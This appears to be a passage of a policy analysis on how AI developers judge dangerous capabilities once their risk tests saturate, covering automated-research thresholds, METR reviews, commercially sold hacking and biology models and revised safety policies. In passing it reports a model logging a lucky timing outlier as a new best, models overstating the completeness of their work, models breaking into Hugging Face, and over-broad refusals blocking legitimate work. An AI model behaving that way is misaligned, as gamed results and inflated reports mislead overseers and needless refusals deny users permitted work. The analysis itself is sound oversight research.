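Anthropic placed Mythos Preview below the threshold mainly because its staff used the model all day and did not find it close to replacing them, especially the senior employees. The official responsible for the company's scaling policy made this judgment after talking to employees and watching their work. Anthropic acknowledged that the basis for the judgment was "inherently difficult to make legible" because the model did so well on any task defined clearly enough to serve as a formal test.

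The company published three examples of failures. In one, the user found four factual errors in a tutorial the model wrote, some of them after asking for a fact-check. In another, the model confidently gave two contradictory answers to a question about Anthropic's software that it could have settled with a single request to the system.

In the third, the model had to make a program faster. After it ran out of improvements, it ran about 160 more experiments, many of which repeated identical code to try to get a faster time by chance. The typical time was about 7.58 microseconds, but the model recorded an outlier of 7.473 microseconds as a new best. This is a small example of the regressional Goodhart effect, and a test that accepted the best time would have rewarded the outlier.

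Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 only in general terms. It reported that the model often stated guesses as facts, exaggerated how complete its work was, skipped important checks and ignored instructions, though these weaknesses were milder than those of some earlier models. Such observations come from real work rather than a test, so training toward a test can't easily distort them. But they depend on who is observing and what they expect, and outsiders can't repeat them. Users may also notice a model's mistakes more readily than a gradual change in how fast the whole company works.

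### Measuring the speed of research

Anthropic also looks for acceleration directly. With Mythos Preview, it introduced an index based on Epoch AI's method for combining many benchmarks into one capability score. It calculates

slope ratio = recent rate of improvement / earlier rate of improvement

If the ratio stays near 1, models are not improving any faster, so AI is probably not speeding up their development much. The index can therefore be used to rule out a large speedup too, but it did not rule one out the first time Anthropic used it. The ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where the recent period began. The index was also imprecise because few of the benchmarks were hard enough to measure Mythos Preview well.

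Anthropic argued that AI had not caused the bend. In interviews, the people behind the main advances told the company that they had made them without significant help from models. Anthropic called this its most direct evidence and the part it could least substantiate in public. METR's doubts about self-reports apply here too, since people who misjudge how much AI speeds up their work may also misjudge how much it contributed to a discovery. Anthropic also pointed out that the index measures past effects. If AI sped up the development of Mythos Preview, the speedup would have come from earlier models, and the effect of Mythos Preview itself would appear only in its successors.

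Staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic replied that progress also takes computing power and that the overall speed-up was below two. By its estimate, doubling the pace of progress would take about ten times more uplift than it saw. If progress rises as a power of productivity,

speed-up = productivity^ε

then a doubling at 40-fold productivity implies an ε of about 0.19, and fourfold productivity gives a speed-up of only about 1.3. If ε were 0.5, fourfold productivity would already double the pace. The all-clear therefore depends heavily on a number that nobody can measure precisely. METR suspected that the fourfold estimate was itself too high, which would make the conclusion safer.

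By September, the index appeared to have jumped once, with Mythos Preview, and then returned to its old rate of improvement. Mythos 5.1 scored 162.0, Opus 5 scored 160.7 and Mythos 5 scored 159.5, but the 95% interval for Mythos 5.1 ran from 158.2 to 169.0, so the index couldn't reliably rank the three. Anthropic has other measures of acceleration but redacts many of them. It said these measures showed no sustained doubling caused by AI, but they lag and could miss a very recent change.

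### CoBench

CoBench, Anthropic's newer internal test, uses real problems that the company's engineers had to solve. The model gets a snapshot of the company's code, logs, messages and documents from a past date and has to work out why something went wrong. An AI grader compares the model's diagnosis with the cause the engineers eventually found, which is not in the snapshot.

The test again lets Anthropic rule out, in a loose sense, that a model could replace its research staff. Anthropic thinks a model able to do so would score at least 85%, and no model it has reported on has come close. *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi's commentary on the August report, gives scores of 54.8% for Mythos Preview, 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 62.8% for an internal model called Model 2 on what is evidently this test. Two more gains as large as the one from Mythos 5 to Model 2 would take a model past 85%. Anthropic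 does not plan to release Model 2, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

CoBench scores don't closely track usefulness. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Opus 5, though Anthropic's staff found it somewhat more useful for this kind of work. It may have scored lower because it ends its investigations earlier. Anthropic doubts that this changed the score much, but a model that stops early may score below its ability.

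CoBench also tests only part of a researcher's job. Each problem has a known cause, and the snapshot contains the records needed to find it. A researcher also has to decide which questions are worth asking and when to abandon an approach. A score below 85% is therefore still good evidence that a model can't replace the staff. But it is weak evidence of whether the model meets the second condition in Anthropic's threshold, because a model that found only 60% of the causes could save engineers a great deal of time.

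### METR's test of Mythos 5.1

Outside testing had the same limitation. In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and said it would need more hard tasks to set an upper limit on the model's abilities. On a separate, more open-ended research task, the model chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information.

To evaluate Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. It also had ten business days to run a few tests. One is Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a restricted version of a competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Another, Sunlight, requires open-ended research and a written report. A third measures reasoning about conceptual arguments.

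Mythos 5.1 did much better on the speedrun than Fable 5 and Opus 5, Anthropic's public models at the time. METR said this was consistent with an above-trend rise in certain abilities relevant to AI research, but thought it plausible that training had optimized the models specifically for similar tasks. Mythos 5.1 remained below expert level on the two tests that need the most judgment. The Anthropic researcher METR interviewed had a similar impression of the model.

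METR concluded that Mythos 5.1 probably could not fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks, though it would noticeably speed up researchers. It reasoned that feedback in much real research is slower, rarer and more expensive than in a benchmark, so the work depends more on foresight and taste. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

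METR (2026) judged the next model, Mythos 5.2, substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks with verifiable results, again largely because of the speedrun, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

### What could produce this pattern

If developers optimize narrowly, a model should improve a lot on tasks where success is easy to score and less on others. For example, a developer can generate many training tasks in which a program measures how fast some code runs, and reward the model for each improvement. Nobody can score research taste as easily. Wang and Huang's result on untested skills leads to the same expectation.

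The model could also show this pattern without any training on similar tasks. In the speedrun, it can check whether each idea worked, so it can make up for poor judgment by trying many ideas. If only 5% of its ideas improve the code, it has a 99% chance of finding at least one improvement in 100 independent tries. In open-ended research, it has no such check to identify which of the 100 ideas was good.

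A third possibility is that the gap comes partly from the choice of comparison. METR compared Mythos 5.1 with other models on the speedrun, but with experts on open-ended work. The model generally beat the public models on all three tests, so its judgment may have improved too and still fallen short of an expert's. METR would need to compare the size of the gains on each test to show that judgment had lagged, and it published no such figures. It may also be harder to elicit a model's full ability in ten days on tasks that rely heavily on judgment.

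An evaluator could test the first explanation by giving all the models the same practice on speedrun-like tasks, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did with ordinary benchmarks. If Mythos 5.1's lead then disappeared, the lead probably came from uneven preparation. The evaluator could test the second explanation by limiting how often a model may measure its results. A model that had relied on persistence would lose more of its advantage than one with good judgment.

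Even if narrow training explains the whole gain, the gain is still a concern, because faster training code is useful to an AI developer however the model learned to write it. A solved hacking puzzle, by contrast, gives an attacker nothing. Narrow training would be a reason to doubt that the model can do the rest of a researcher's job, but it would be much weaker evidence against the partial automation that METR described in its review of the February report.

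### Evidence that outsiders can't see

In its August risk report, Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence than before, because its most concrete tests had saturated and it saw early signs of possible acceleration. The evaluator METR agreed in its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold by that date.

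METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* drew on extensive internal data from Anthropic. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other AI developers move faster. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR and Anthropic's own researchers were both very uncertain about how to combine it. Such evidence has replaced a test of kernel speed-ups. Anyone could compare that test's result with a 300-fold threshold, even without being able to run the test, but few people can check the new evidence.

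## When the dangerous capability is also the product

The ability to speed up AI research is commercially valuable, as Anthropic's redactions suggest, and so are most of the other abilities dangerous-capability tests measure. Security teams pay for models that find software flaws, and drug companies pay for models that help design proteins. Developers therefore train for these skills whether or not they are trying to change the results of a risk test, and scores rise because the models have become more capable.

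When a developer improves a dangerous capability in order to sell it, the higher test score can be accurate, unlike one that comes from leaked answers. But the developer then has reason to publish the score both to warn the public and to advertise to customers.

### Hacking ability as a security product

OpenAI gives the clearest statement of a training aim in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). It says it trained GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol for security specialists, to find unknown flaws, develop chains of exploits and refuse fewer risky requests. Daybreak, OpenAI's program for approved defenders, offers general models such as Sol with fewer safeguards in its Blue tier and the specialized models in its Red tier.

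ExploitGym and ExploitBench measure nearly the same skill that Red customers get. OpenAI presented GPT-5.6-Cyber's results on both as evidence of its performance, and in the same post rated the model High in cybersecurity. OpenAI also presented a result on The Last Ones, a test that AISI built to measure danger, as evidence of performance. In August, its sales page for *Daybreak* listed Sol's 7 completed attacks in 10 attempts on that test under the heading "Frontier performance".

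OpenAI presented Astra's hacking ability as both a strength and a danger on the same day. In the launch post, it listed the model's perfect ExploitBench score alongside records in mathematics and abstract reasoning, and said further down that the model met the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) begins with the same ability, but presents it as the reason for stronger protections.

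In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic also warns that the spread of such hacking ability could have severe consequences, and gives the price its partners will pay for Mythos Preview once their free credits run out. It cites the model's score on CyberGym to support both the warning and the offer.

Claude Security, another Anthropic product, does only part of an attacker's work. It scans a customer's code, explains each flaw and how to reproduce it, and suggests a fix. The most similar risk tests are those in which a model must find flaws, such as some of Irregular's FrontierCyber challenges. Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta* (2026) presents the product as an achievement but warns that the next models will be particularly good at exploiting flaws on their own. According to CyberScoop, users patched more than 2,100 flaws with it in three weeks.

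It is less clear whether Anthropic trained Mythos Preview to hack. The company attributes the model's hacking ability to its strong coding and reasoning, and the article *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic did not train it on security tasks. *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026), a blog post whose author claims no inside information, argues that Anthropic did. It points out that the model improved far more at hacking than at most other things, and that hacking is well suited to automated training because a program can easily check whether an attack worked. Anthropic might even have reused the environments it had built for its safety tests.

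If it did, the tests became training material. But the evidence is circumstantial. Mythos Preview also got much better at coding, which hacking depends on, so training in coding alone could have produced much the same pattern.

### Life-science products

Companies already use one biology test both to detect danger and to promote a product. Anthropic uses Dyno Therapeutics' RNA task to test models for dangerous capabilities related to new biological weapons, with its first threshold at the specialists' 75th percentile. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) reports results on what is evidently the same task to promote GPT-Rosalind, a model for drug discovery and other biological research. The model ranked above the 95th percentile in prediction and around the 84th in design. These figures don't show that GPT-Rosalind would pass Anthropic's threshold, because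 OpenAI counted the best of ten submissions, which makes a model look stronger than an average would.

A later version of GPT-Rosalind improved most on LabWorkBench, the test closest to the virology tests. OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* describes LabWorkBench as a test of whether a model can troubleshoot and improve real laboratory protocols. GPT-Rosalind scored 63.2%, against 55.8% for GPT-5.5. Its gains in medicinal chemistry and genomics were only 2.4 and 1.2 points. OpenAI also says it designed LifeSciBench to measure the model's usefulness and keep improving it. This is direct evidence that OpenAI uses benchmarks to guide the product's development, but not that it uses any risk test this way.

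OpenAI describes these results as achievements and deals with the danger through access rules. Customers must do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse and limit the model to approved users.

Both companies have also had models design proteins that bind to a chosen target, which is how many medicines work. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) reports that 354 of 1,320 designs (27%) bound in laboratory tests, including at least one for 14 of the 15 targets. The typical rate is 10% to 15%. The models worked with almost no human help, but they used existing protein-design software and up to 12,500 hours of computing on high-end chips. Anthropic presents this as a scientific advance and, in the same post, warns that such skills could help someone develop a biological weapon.

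OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published as a science result on November 24, 2026, reports evidence of binding across five targets. A week earlier, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra as a High-capability model in biology. Risk testing already covers the same kind of work. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* lists protein-design workflows among the tasks at which that model excelled.

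Customers want to automate research as well. In OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), a model connected to an automated laboratory cut the cost of producing a protein by 40%. Anthropic's *Claude Team plan for scientists* quotes the drug company Genentech on its plans for autonomous laboratories. The nearest product for AI research is the coding agent, which the developers' own staff use all day. The developers have an obvious reason to train for that skill, but this is again circumstantial evidence that they did.

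| Product or result | Nearest risk test | How the developer presents the ability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | ExploitGym, ExploitBench | Achievement and danger |
| Project Glasswing | CyberGym, Firefox exploits | Achievement and danger |
| Claude Security | Flaw-finding tasks in FrontierCyber | Achievement, with a warning about later models |
| GPT-Rosalind | Dyno's RNA task, virology troubleshooting | Achievement, with restricted access |
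| Claude's protein designs | Protein-design workflows, Dyno's tasks | Achievement and danger |
| GPT-6 protein designs | Protein-design workflows | Achievement |

### What specialized training changed

OpenAI built GPT-5.6-Cyber from Sol and tested both models, so comparing them is close to an experiment on whether commercial training improves hacking in general or only performance on similar tasks. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better on ExploitGym and on an internal test of finding unknown flaws and judging their severity. But Sol did better on ExploitBench, which leaves more of the target's defenses on and gives the model less information about the flaw. Sol also did better on a test that partly grades the written report.

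If the extra training had made GPT-5.6-Cyber a much better hacker in general, the model should have led on both exploit-writing tests, but it trailed on ExploitBench. Its lead on ExploitGym therefore probably overstates the gain in wider ability. The comparison is imperfect, however, because GPT-5.6-Cyber tends to reason at greater length, and its deficit on ExploitBench shrank when OpenAI raised the limit from 300 turns to 600. Sol may also have refused some ExploitGym tasks, in which case part of GPT-5.6-Cyber's lead came from greater willingness rather than skill.

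Evidence of real ability has to come from outside the benchmarks. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two previously unknown flaws in V8, and Google has fixed one of them. OpenAI also has a project that uses its models to find and fix flaws in open-source software. According to the updated page for OpenAI's *Daybreak*, maintainers had accepted 458 of the project's patches by November, up from 143 in August. Human experts check the findings and help with the patches, so these numbers reflect their work too. But a model can't produce a patch that maintainers accept by memorizing a test.

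### Pressure on the interpretation

Commercial pressure can also affect what a developer concludes from a score, though this is harder to document. OpenAI said GPT-5.6-Cyber had improved on tasks it was directly trained for, but not enough to reach a Critical rating. That rating would have required stronger safeguards for a model that was ready for customers. OpenAI promised to publish a system card later, so outsiders could not check the judgment at launch.

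The judgment may still have been correct. The Critical level requires a model to work without human intervention, and OpenAI's account of the V8 flaws is unclear about how much its researchers contributed. Three weeks later, after delaying parts of Astra's development and release, OpenAI rated it Critical. This is evidence against the idea that the company avoids the rating whenever it would be inconvenient.

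A developer can also gain from making a model sound dangerous. *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* complains that companies have gone back to creating hype by calling models too dangerous to release. None of these documents shows that sales considerations raised or lowered a rating.

There is better evidence that customers influence safeguards. Security researchers complained that GPT-5.5-Cyber refused too often. GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3% of the requests in OpenAI's test of advanced hacking prompts, and its successor completed 95.0%. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organizations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview.

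### Whether a commercial aim makes a score more believable

A high score is easier to believe when the developer is selling the skill. Customers would soon notice if a model could solve benchmark tasks but not find flaws in their code. Commercial projects can also pay for checks that risk tests often lack. Two outside companies made and tested proteins designed by Claude in a laboratory, whereas Anthropic doubts that designs that pass its DNA-screening test would work biologically.

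A commercial aim should also make some low scores more believable. A developer that wants to sell a skill has a strong incentive to elicit it, so a model's failure after that effort resembles a failure after worst-case training. And if a developer reported weak results on a risk test while advertising the same skill to customers, outsiders could notice the contradiction.

Customer results are not neutral evidence, though, because developers choose which testimonials to publish and subsidize much of the use. Besides Anthropic's credits for Project Glasswing, OpenAI is offering $1 billion in subsidized Daybreak access. One of the endorsements of GPT-5.6-Cyber came from the technology chief of SpecterOps, which also helped AISI build the Zero Energy range. This doesn't show that anything was wrong with the range, but it does show that the people who write the tests sometimes also use the product.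 Most customers are experts with legal access to the systems or laboratories they need, so their success is weak evidence of what a novice criminal could do.

Product measures can also miss what matters for safety. OpenAI's page for *Rosalind* advertises a 19.6% gain in performance per token on LabWorkBench. That lowers customers' costs, but a model could achieve it by giving shorter answers, without knowing any more biology.

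The opposing argument is that even a developer that believes the score is unlikely to stop building an ability customers are paying for, which leaves safeguards as the only response. OpenAI released Astra on September 3, two days after it announced the Critical rating. It relied on stronger protections and planned to limit who could use the most advanced hacking skills. Anthropic held Mythos Preview back from the public in April but said it eventually wanted customers to use models of that class at scale.

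The strength of this objection depends on where the ability comes from. If hacking skill is a by-product of coding skill, as Anthropic says of Mythos Preview, a developer could avoid it only by giving up much of its main product. But OpenAI made a separate decision to do the extra training that produced GPT-5.6-Cyber, and could have skipped it. Building a biology model for drug companies is also a separate decision. Developers can filter hazardous biology out of training data, but they have less reason to when customers want a model that knows biology well.

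Developers reply that defenders need these skills before attackers get them. *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* predicts that open models could match Mythos Preview at hacking within about a year, and supports Project Glasswing for that reason. This reply is stronger for hacking than for biology, because a software company can fix a flaw soon after a model finds it, while a vaccine or treatment takes much longer to develop. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* offers GPT-Rosalind to vetted partners who work on such defenses, but access to a model does not remove the delay.

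### One model for the public and another for vetted users

Developers now often sell the same model in two forms. For example, Anthropic's public version, Fable, blocks certain work in hacking and biology, while Mythos is the same model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic deliberately made these blocks cautious at launch, so they also stop some legitimate security work.

A capability score measured on Mythos applies to Fable only if an attacker gets past the safeguards. A score measured on Fable itself can be nearly meaningless because the model refuses so many questions. OpenAI left Fable 5 and 5.1 out of three life-science comparisons because the models refused most of the questions. SecureBio found that two other models refused between 35% and 90% of the questions on two biology tests, yet beat an OpenAI pre-release model on the questions they answered. If a model refuses 90% of a test and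 gets 70% of the rest right, its raw score is 7%. Counting only the answered questions gives 70%, but that may also mislead, because a model probably doesn't refuse at random.

For OpenAI's models, the two forms differ mainly in what the model itself has learned to refuse. Sol completed 1.5% of the advanced hacking requests with all its safeguards and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue access, which removes the external filters, while the specialized model completed 95.0%. These were direct requests. When OpenAI tested a separate set of attempts to trick the models, Sol refused only 59% and Astra 91.5%. The hacking scores OpenAI announced for Astra come from the model with reduced safeguards, so they show what an attacker could get by defeating the protections rather than what an ordinary customer gets.

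For vetted users, the capability score applies almost directly, so the public's protection depends on the vetting, the monitoring and the security of each account. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers, and Anthropic and the US government jointly review every organization in the top one. Individuals can apply only for the lowest tier, but even that includes Mythos 5.1. Anyone who steals such an account also gets its reduced safeguards. Anthropic has given members of the lowest tier until December 15 to adopt phishing-resistant login methods, and OpenAI has required hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts since September.

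The group of vetted users has grown quickly. In April, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its launch partners and just over 40 other organizations. By early June, it had given access to more than 200 companies and governments, and in October it opened the program that includes individuals. OpenAI lets companies such as IBM and CrowdStrike build its security models into their own products, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*. As access spreads, the same model, with the same capability score, poses more risk.

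Since August, Anthropic has also offered Mythos 5 through Claude Security, where customers never control the model and receive only its findings and suggested fixes. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that this is much safer, because a user can't tell the model to write an exploit. However, a description of an unfixed flaw also helps attackers, so the arrangement is safe only if customers scan nothing but their own code.

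Blocking a skill in one model also achieves little if another public model has it. Anthropic blocks protein design in Fable 5, but its older public model, Opus 4.8, produced binding proteins in 22.6% of its designs, compared with 26.7% for Mythos Preview under similar conditions. Opus 4.8 also succeeded on TNFα, a difficult target for arthritis drugs, where Mythos Preview failed. A developer therefore can't assume that a model that is weaker overall is weaker at every dangerous task.

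## What developers and governments decide when a test is saturated

A test gives a useful warning only if its result changes what someone does. When a test can no longer rule out a dangerous capability, the developer still has to decide whether to release the model and with what protections. In that situation, developers have treated the capability threshold as crossed, called the result inconclusive, relied on experts or rewritten the threshold. Anthropic has done all four since May 2025.

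### Treating the threshold as crossed

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the protections it had designed for models that can help novices make known weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could give such help, but it could not rule this out from its tests.

Anthropic's 2025 policy made stronger safeguards the default. The company could release a model without them only if the model was far enough below the threshold. Otherwise it had to add them and check that the model did not need even more. According to the change history in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company had stopped relying on fixed tests in October 2024 and begun to require a positive case that a model was well below each threshold. If a test was saturated and the company could not make that case, it therefore had to add safeguards.

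OpenAI took the same approach to hacking in February 2026, when it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High without proof that the model had reached that level. OpenAI has strengthened its hacking safeguards with every launch since. For GPT-5.6, it added classifiers that check the model's internal activity for signs of misuse.

OpenAI treated Astra with precaution in August 2026 and gave it a firm Critical rating in September. A model can reach that level either by finding and exploiting unknown flaws or by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a goal. The August result led OpenAI to pause some work on Astra and to introduce isolated test environments and stronger protection for the weights of its more capable models.

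OpenAI also delayed parts of Astra's development and release, but test scores were only one reason. The company paused some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks to secure its systems because its models had broken into Hugging Face in July. It held back certain larger training runs for future versions of Astra for longer, and restarted a large one on August 28.

Precautions can disrupt ordinary users' work. OpenAI warned that Astra's safety checks might interrupt legitimate work, even work unrelated to security. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the biology blocks on its public model by about 85% in August because they stopped too many harmless requests. It kept the blocks on riskier subjects such as virology and toxicology.

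Once a developer assumes that a model is dangerous, safety depends on whether the safeguards work, which a capability test can't show. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's weapons classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access.

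Anthropic later had a model search the transcripts. Anthropic staff read the 62 high-risk transcripts that didn't come from the company's own teams or from deliberate red teaming, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company still concluded that other similar gaps were more likely than it had thought.

### Calling the result inconclusive

Anthropic responded differently to a test of automated influence campaigns. The test, summarized in *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, requires a model to run a whole campaign on simulated social media, where it faces moderation and opposition. One scenario is a campaign to suppress voting. Anthropic runs the test on a helpful-only model.

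Anthropic ran an updated version of the test and found that Opus 5 was far from able to run such an operation by itself. On September 1, 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 had scored in the range associated with its "Tier 2" threshold for harmful manipulation. It called this result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and the targets were simulated, not human.

Both reasons are fair. Simulated users may be easier to influence than people, so a high score is weak evidence of danger. But the targets were just as artificial when Opus 5 scored low, and Anthropic treated that result as reassuring. The two readings are consistent if a model that fails against easy targets would also fail against people. In that case, Mythos 5.1's high score left Anthropic unable to rule out the danger, as it had been with Opus 4.

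"Inconclusive" and "cannot rule out" can therefore describe the same evidence, but they suggest different actions. Anthropic's doubts about Opus 4 led it to add safeguards, while its summary of the Mythos 5.1 results lists no new safeguard for the influence finding. The difference may be justified, because a pandemic could do far more harm than an influence campaign, and the finished model may refuse to run such a campaign, as Opus 5 did. But those would be reasons to accept the risk, and they would need their own evidence.

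### Leaving the decision to experts

Anthropic relied mainly on experts' impressions when it concluded, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the specialists needed to develop a new biological weapon. It released the public version, Fable 5.1, with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. According to gentic.news, a less reliable source, Anthropic had already introduced protections against both known and new weapons for Mythos 5, although it judged that Mythos 5 had reached only the threshold for known weapons. If so, the experts' judgment made little difference to what the public could do with the model.

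Under the July 2026 policy, Anthropic's specialists draft each risk report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether its assessment is adequate and how to respond, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. The board and the trust must approve the report only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway.

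Outsiders have limited means of checking these judgments. Anthropic commits to a full outside review only when a model has crossed the automated-research threshold and the report on it leaves out so much that readers can't assess the conclusion. The trust can also request a review but had not done so for the August report, according to The Next Web. Inside the company, at least 200 employees must receive the full report. Under the policy before July, all staff with ordinary clearance received it.

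An outside judgment can also be out of date by the time it appears. METR formed its view of Mythos 5.2's research ability by September 23, using access to the model and some information from Anthropic. Anthropic published that view in the model's system card on November 9, four days after METR published its much better-informed assessment of research at the company.

### Rewriting the threshold

Anthropic changed two of its thresholds in 2026. The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), from February, with the July version.

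| | February 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New weapons: help from the model | It significantly helps threat actors, such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources | It takes the place of scarce experts, so a well-funded team no longer needs one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists |
| New weapons: possible harm | Far worse than COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| Automated AI research | A model could fit two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Models could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or progress doubles, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further |

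#### New weapons

Anthropic changed the weapons threshold on May 26, two weeks before METR published its evaluation of Mythos 5. Anthropic said the new wording would "better track the threat model of concern". The threshold is now harder to reach in one respect, because a model has to replace an expert and not just help one, but easier in another, because the weapon no longer has to be far worse than COVID-19.

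The new wording may have changed whether existing models meet the threshold. Anthropic's August risk report, as described by The Next Web, states that the company's models may significantly help relevant threat actors but do not meet the new threshold. Under the February wording, that much help might have been enough, depending on how destructive the resulting weapon could be.

On the blog thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts expert substitution as a reasonable main scenario but worries that Anthropic will neglect other routes to a weapon. He also objects to changing a rule when a model is about to trigger it. Safety frameworks began as promises to take a certain action if a certain thing happened. Mowshowitz argues that a developer should sometimes keep such a promise even if it now thinks the rule is wrong, because otherwise it can always find a reason to exempt the latest case.

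There is also a good case for the revision. Almost any capable research assistant gives a team of biologists significant help, so a threshold based on such help may no longer identify the models that remove the main obstacle to a new weapon. On the February rewrite of the whole policy, GovAI argued that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company won't follow. But it feared that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

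Anthropic could answer part of the objection by applying the old and new wording of the threshold to the same model and publishing both results. Readers could then see whether the model was below the threshold because of what it could do or because the definition had changed.

#### Automated research

Anthropic revised the research threshold twice. In April, it specified that the doubling refers to progress in AI capabilities overall, not to researchers' productivity. The July policy gives an example. Suppose that in a normal year, developers use three times as much computing power and make their algorithms three times as efficient. Together these are equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power. Two such years in one would give

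9 × 9 = 81

so a doubled pace means an 81-fold increase in a year, not an 18-fold one.

Anthropic also decided in the July revision that AI does not cross the threshold if it only prevents a slowdown. Suppose progress would have fallen from ninefold to threefold a year without AI, but AI tools keep it at ninefold. AI has then doubled the pace compared with what it would have been, since threefold progress takes two years to reach ninefold (3 × 3 = 9), but progress is no faster than before. Anthropic excludes this case because the pace may stay constant. It wants the threshold to capture the start of a feedback loop and admits that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

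This reasoning fits the danger Anthropic describes, but the change makes the threshold harder to test. The February wording concerned what a model could do, so an evaluator could at least try to design a test for it. The pace of progress depends on a whole company and several generations of models, so no test of a single model can measure it. Records of past progress show an acceleration only after it has begun.

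### A threshold met by forecast

The July wording partly deals with this delay by letting Anthropic act on a doubling it expects but has not yet observed. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on November 10 the company disclosed in an amended stock-market prospectus that it had met the research threshold. It based this judgment on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, it had judged that Mythos 5.2 itself did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain.

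Anthropic had reason not to wait for clear measurements. In the first version of the prospectus, in October, it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later, it added that it had been late to notice such acceleration before.

The August risk report shows that a precise limit helps little. Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR, which saw the unredacted version, calculated from the report's figures that the factor was 1.97. In the policy's example, a factor of 1.97 instead of 2 would mean a 76-fold increase in a year instead of an 81-fold one, and no existing measure of AI progress can reliably distinguish the two. METR thought Anthropic might already have crossed the threshold by July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking it had not.

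Forecasts are even harder for outsiders to check than judgments about the present. Anthropic's redactions kept METR from reporting the company's forecasts for future models. In the prospectus, Anthropic did not say which models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when. In the review *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) titled the section on automated research "We Are Being Gaslit Here".

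It is also unclear what the decision changes. Anthropic's plan for this threshold includes logging all critical AI development, using AI to search the logs for security threats, and pursuing ambitious security research. But the rule that can require outside review applies to reports on a model that has crossed the threshold, and Anthropic has not said that any existing model has done so.

A separate promise covers models that Anthropic will develop "imminently". If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it must delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic said it was still evaluating what meeting the threshold implies.

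### What laws and governments require

Existing laws mostly govern how developers assess and report risks rather than setting a score that counts as too high. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they judge whether a model has reached a dangerous threshold. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. The law does not require a particular test or set a pass mark, so a developer whose tests have saturated can rely on other evidence.

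The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more detailed. Signing it is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, hacking, loss of human control and harmful manipulation. They must also define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. Saturation makes it difficult to show that a model is below the next tier, because doing so requires a test that the model can still fail.

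Anthropic's scaling policy has no threshold for manipulation, so the tier in the influence test probably comes from its separate compliance framework for the California law and the EU code. If so, the inconclusive result left open which tier Mythos 5.1 was in.

Lawmakers can also impose duties that don't depend on a test. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed new rules for developers that both train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and have either AI revenue above $500 million a year or a research budget above $1 billion. A saturated test could not exempt a company from such rules. But Anthropic expects that dangerous models may eventually take less computation to train, and says a threshold based on capability might then make sense. Regulators would then need tests again to identify dangerous models.

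Governments also test some models themselves. OpenAI said in August that it would work with government agencies to test Astra, and the UK's AISI later ran the model on its Zero Energy range. AISI depends on developers for access to models, especially versions without safeguards.

### Precaution and judgment compared

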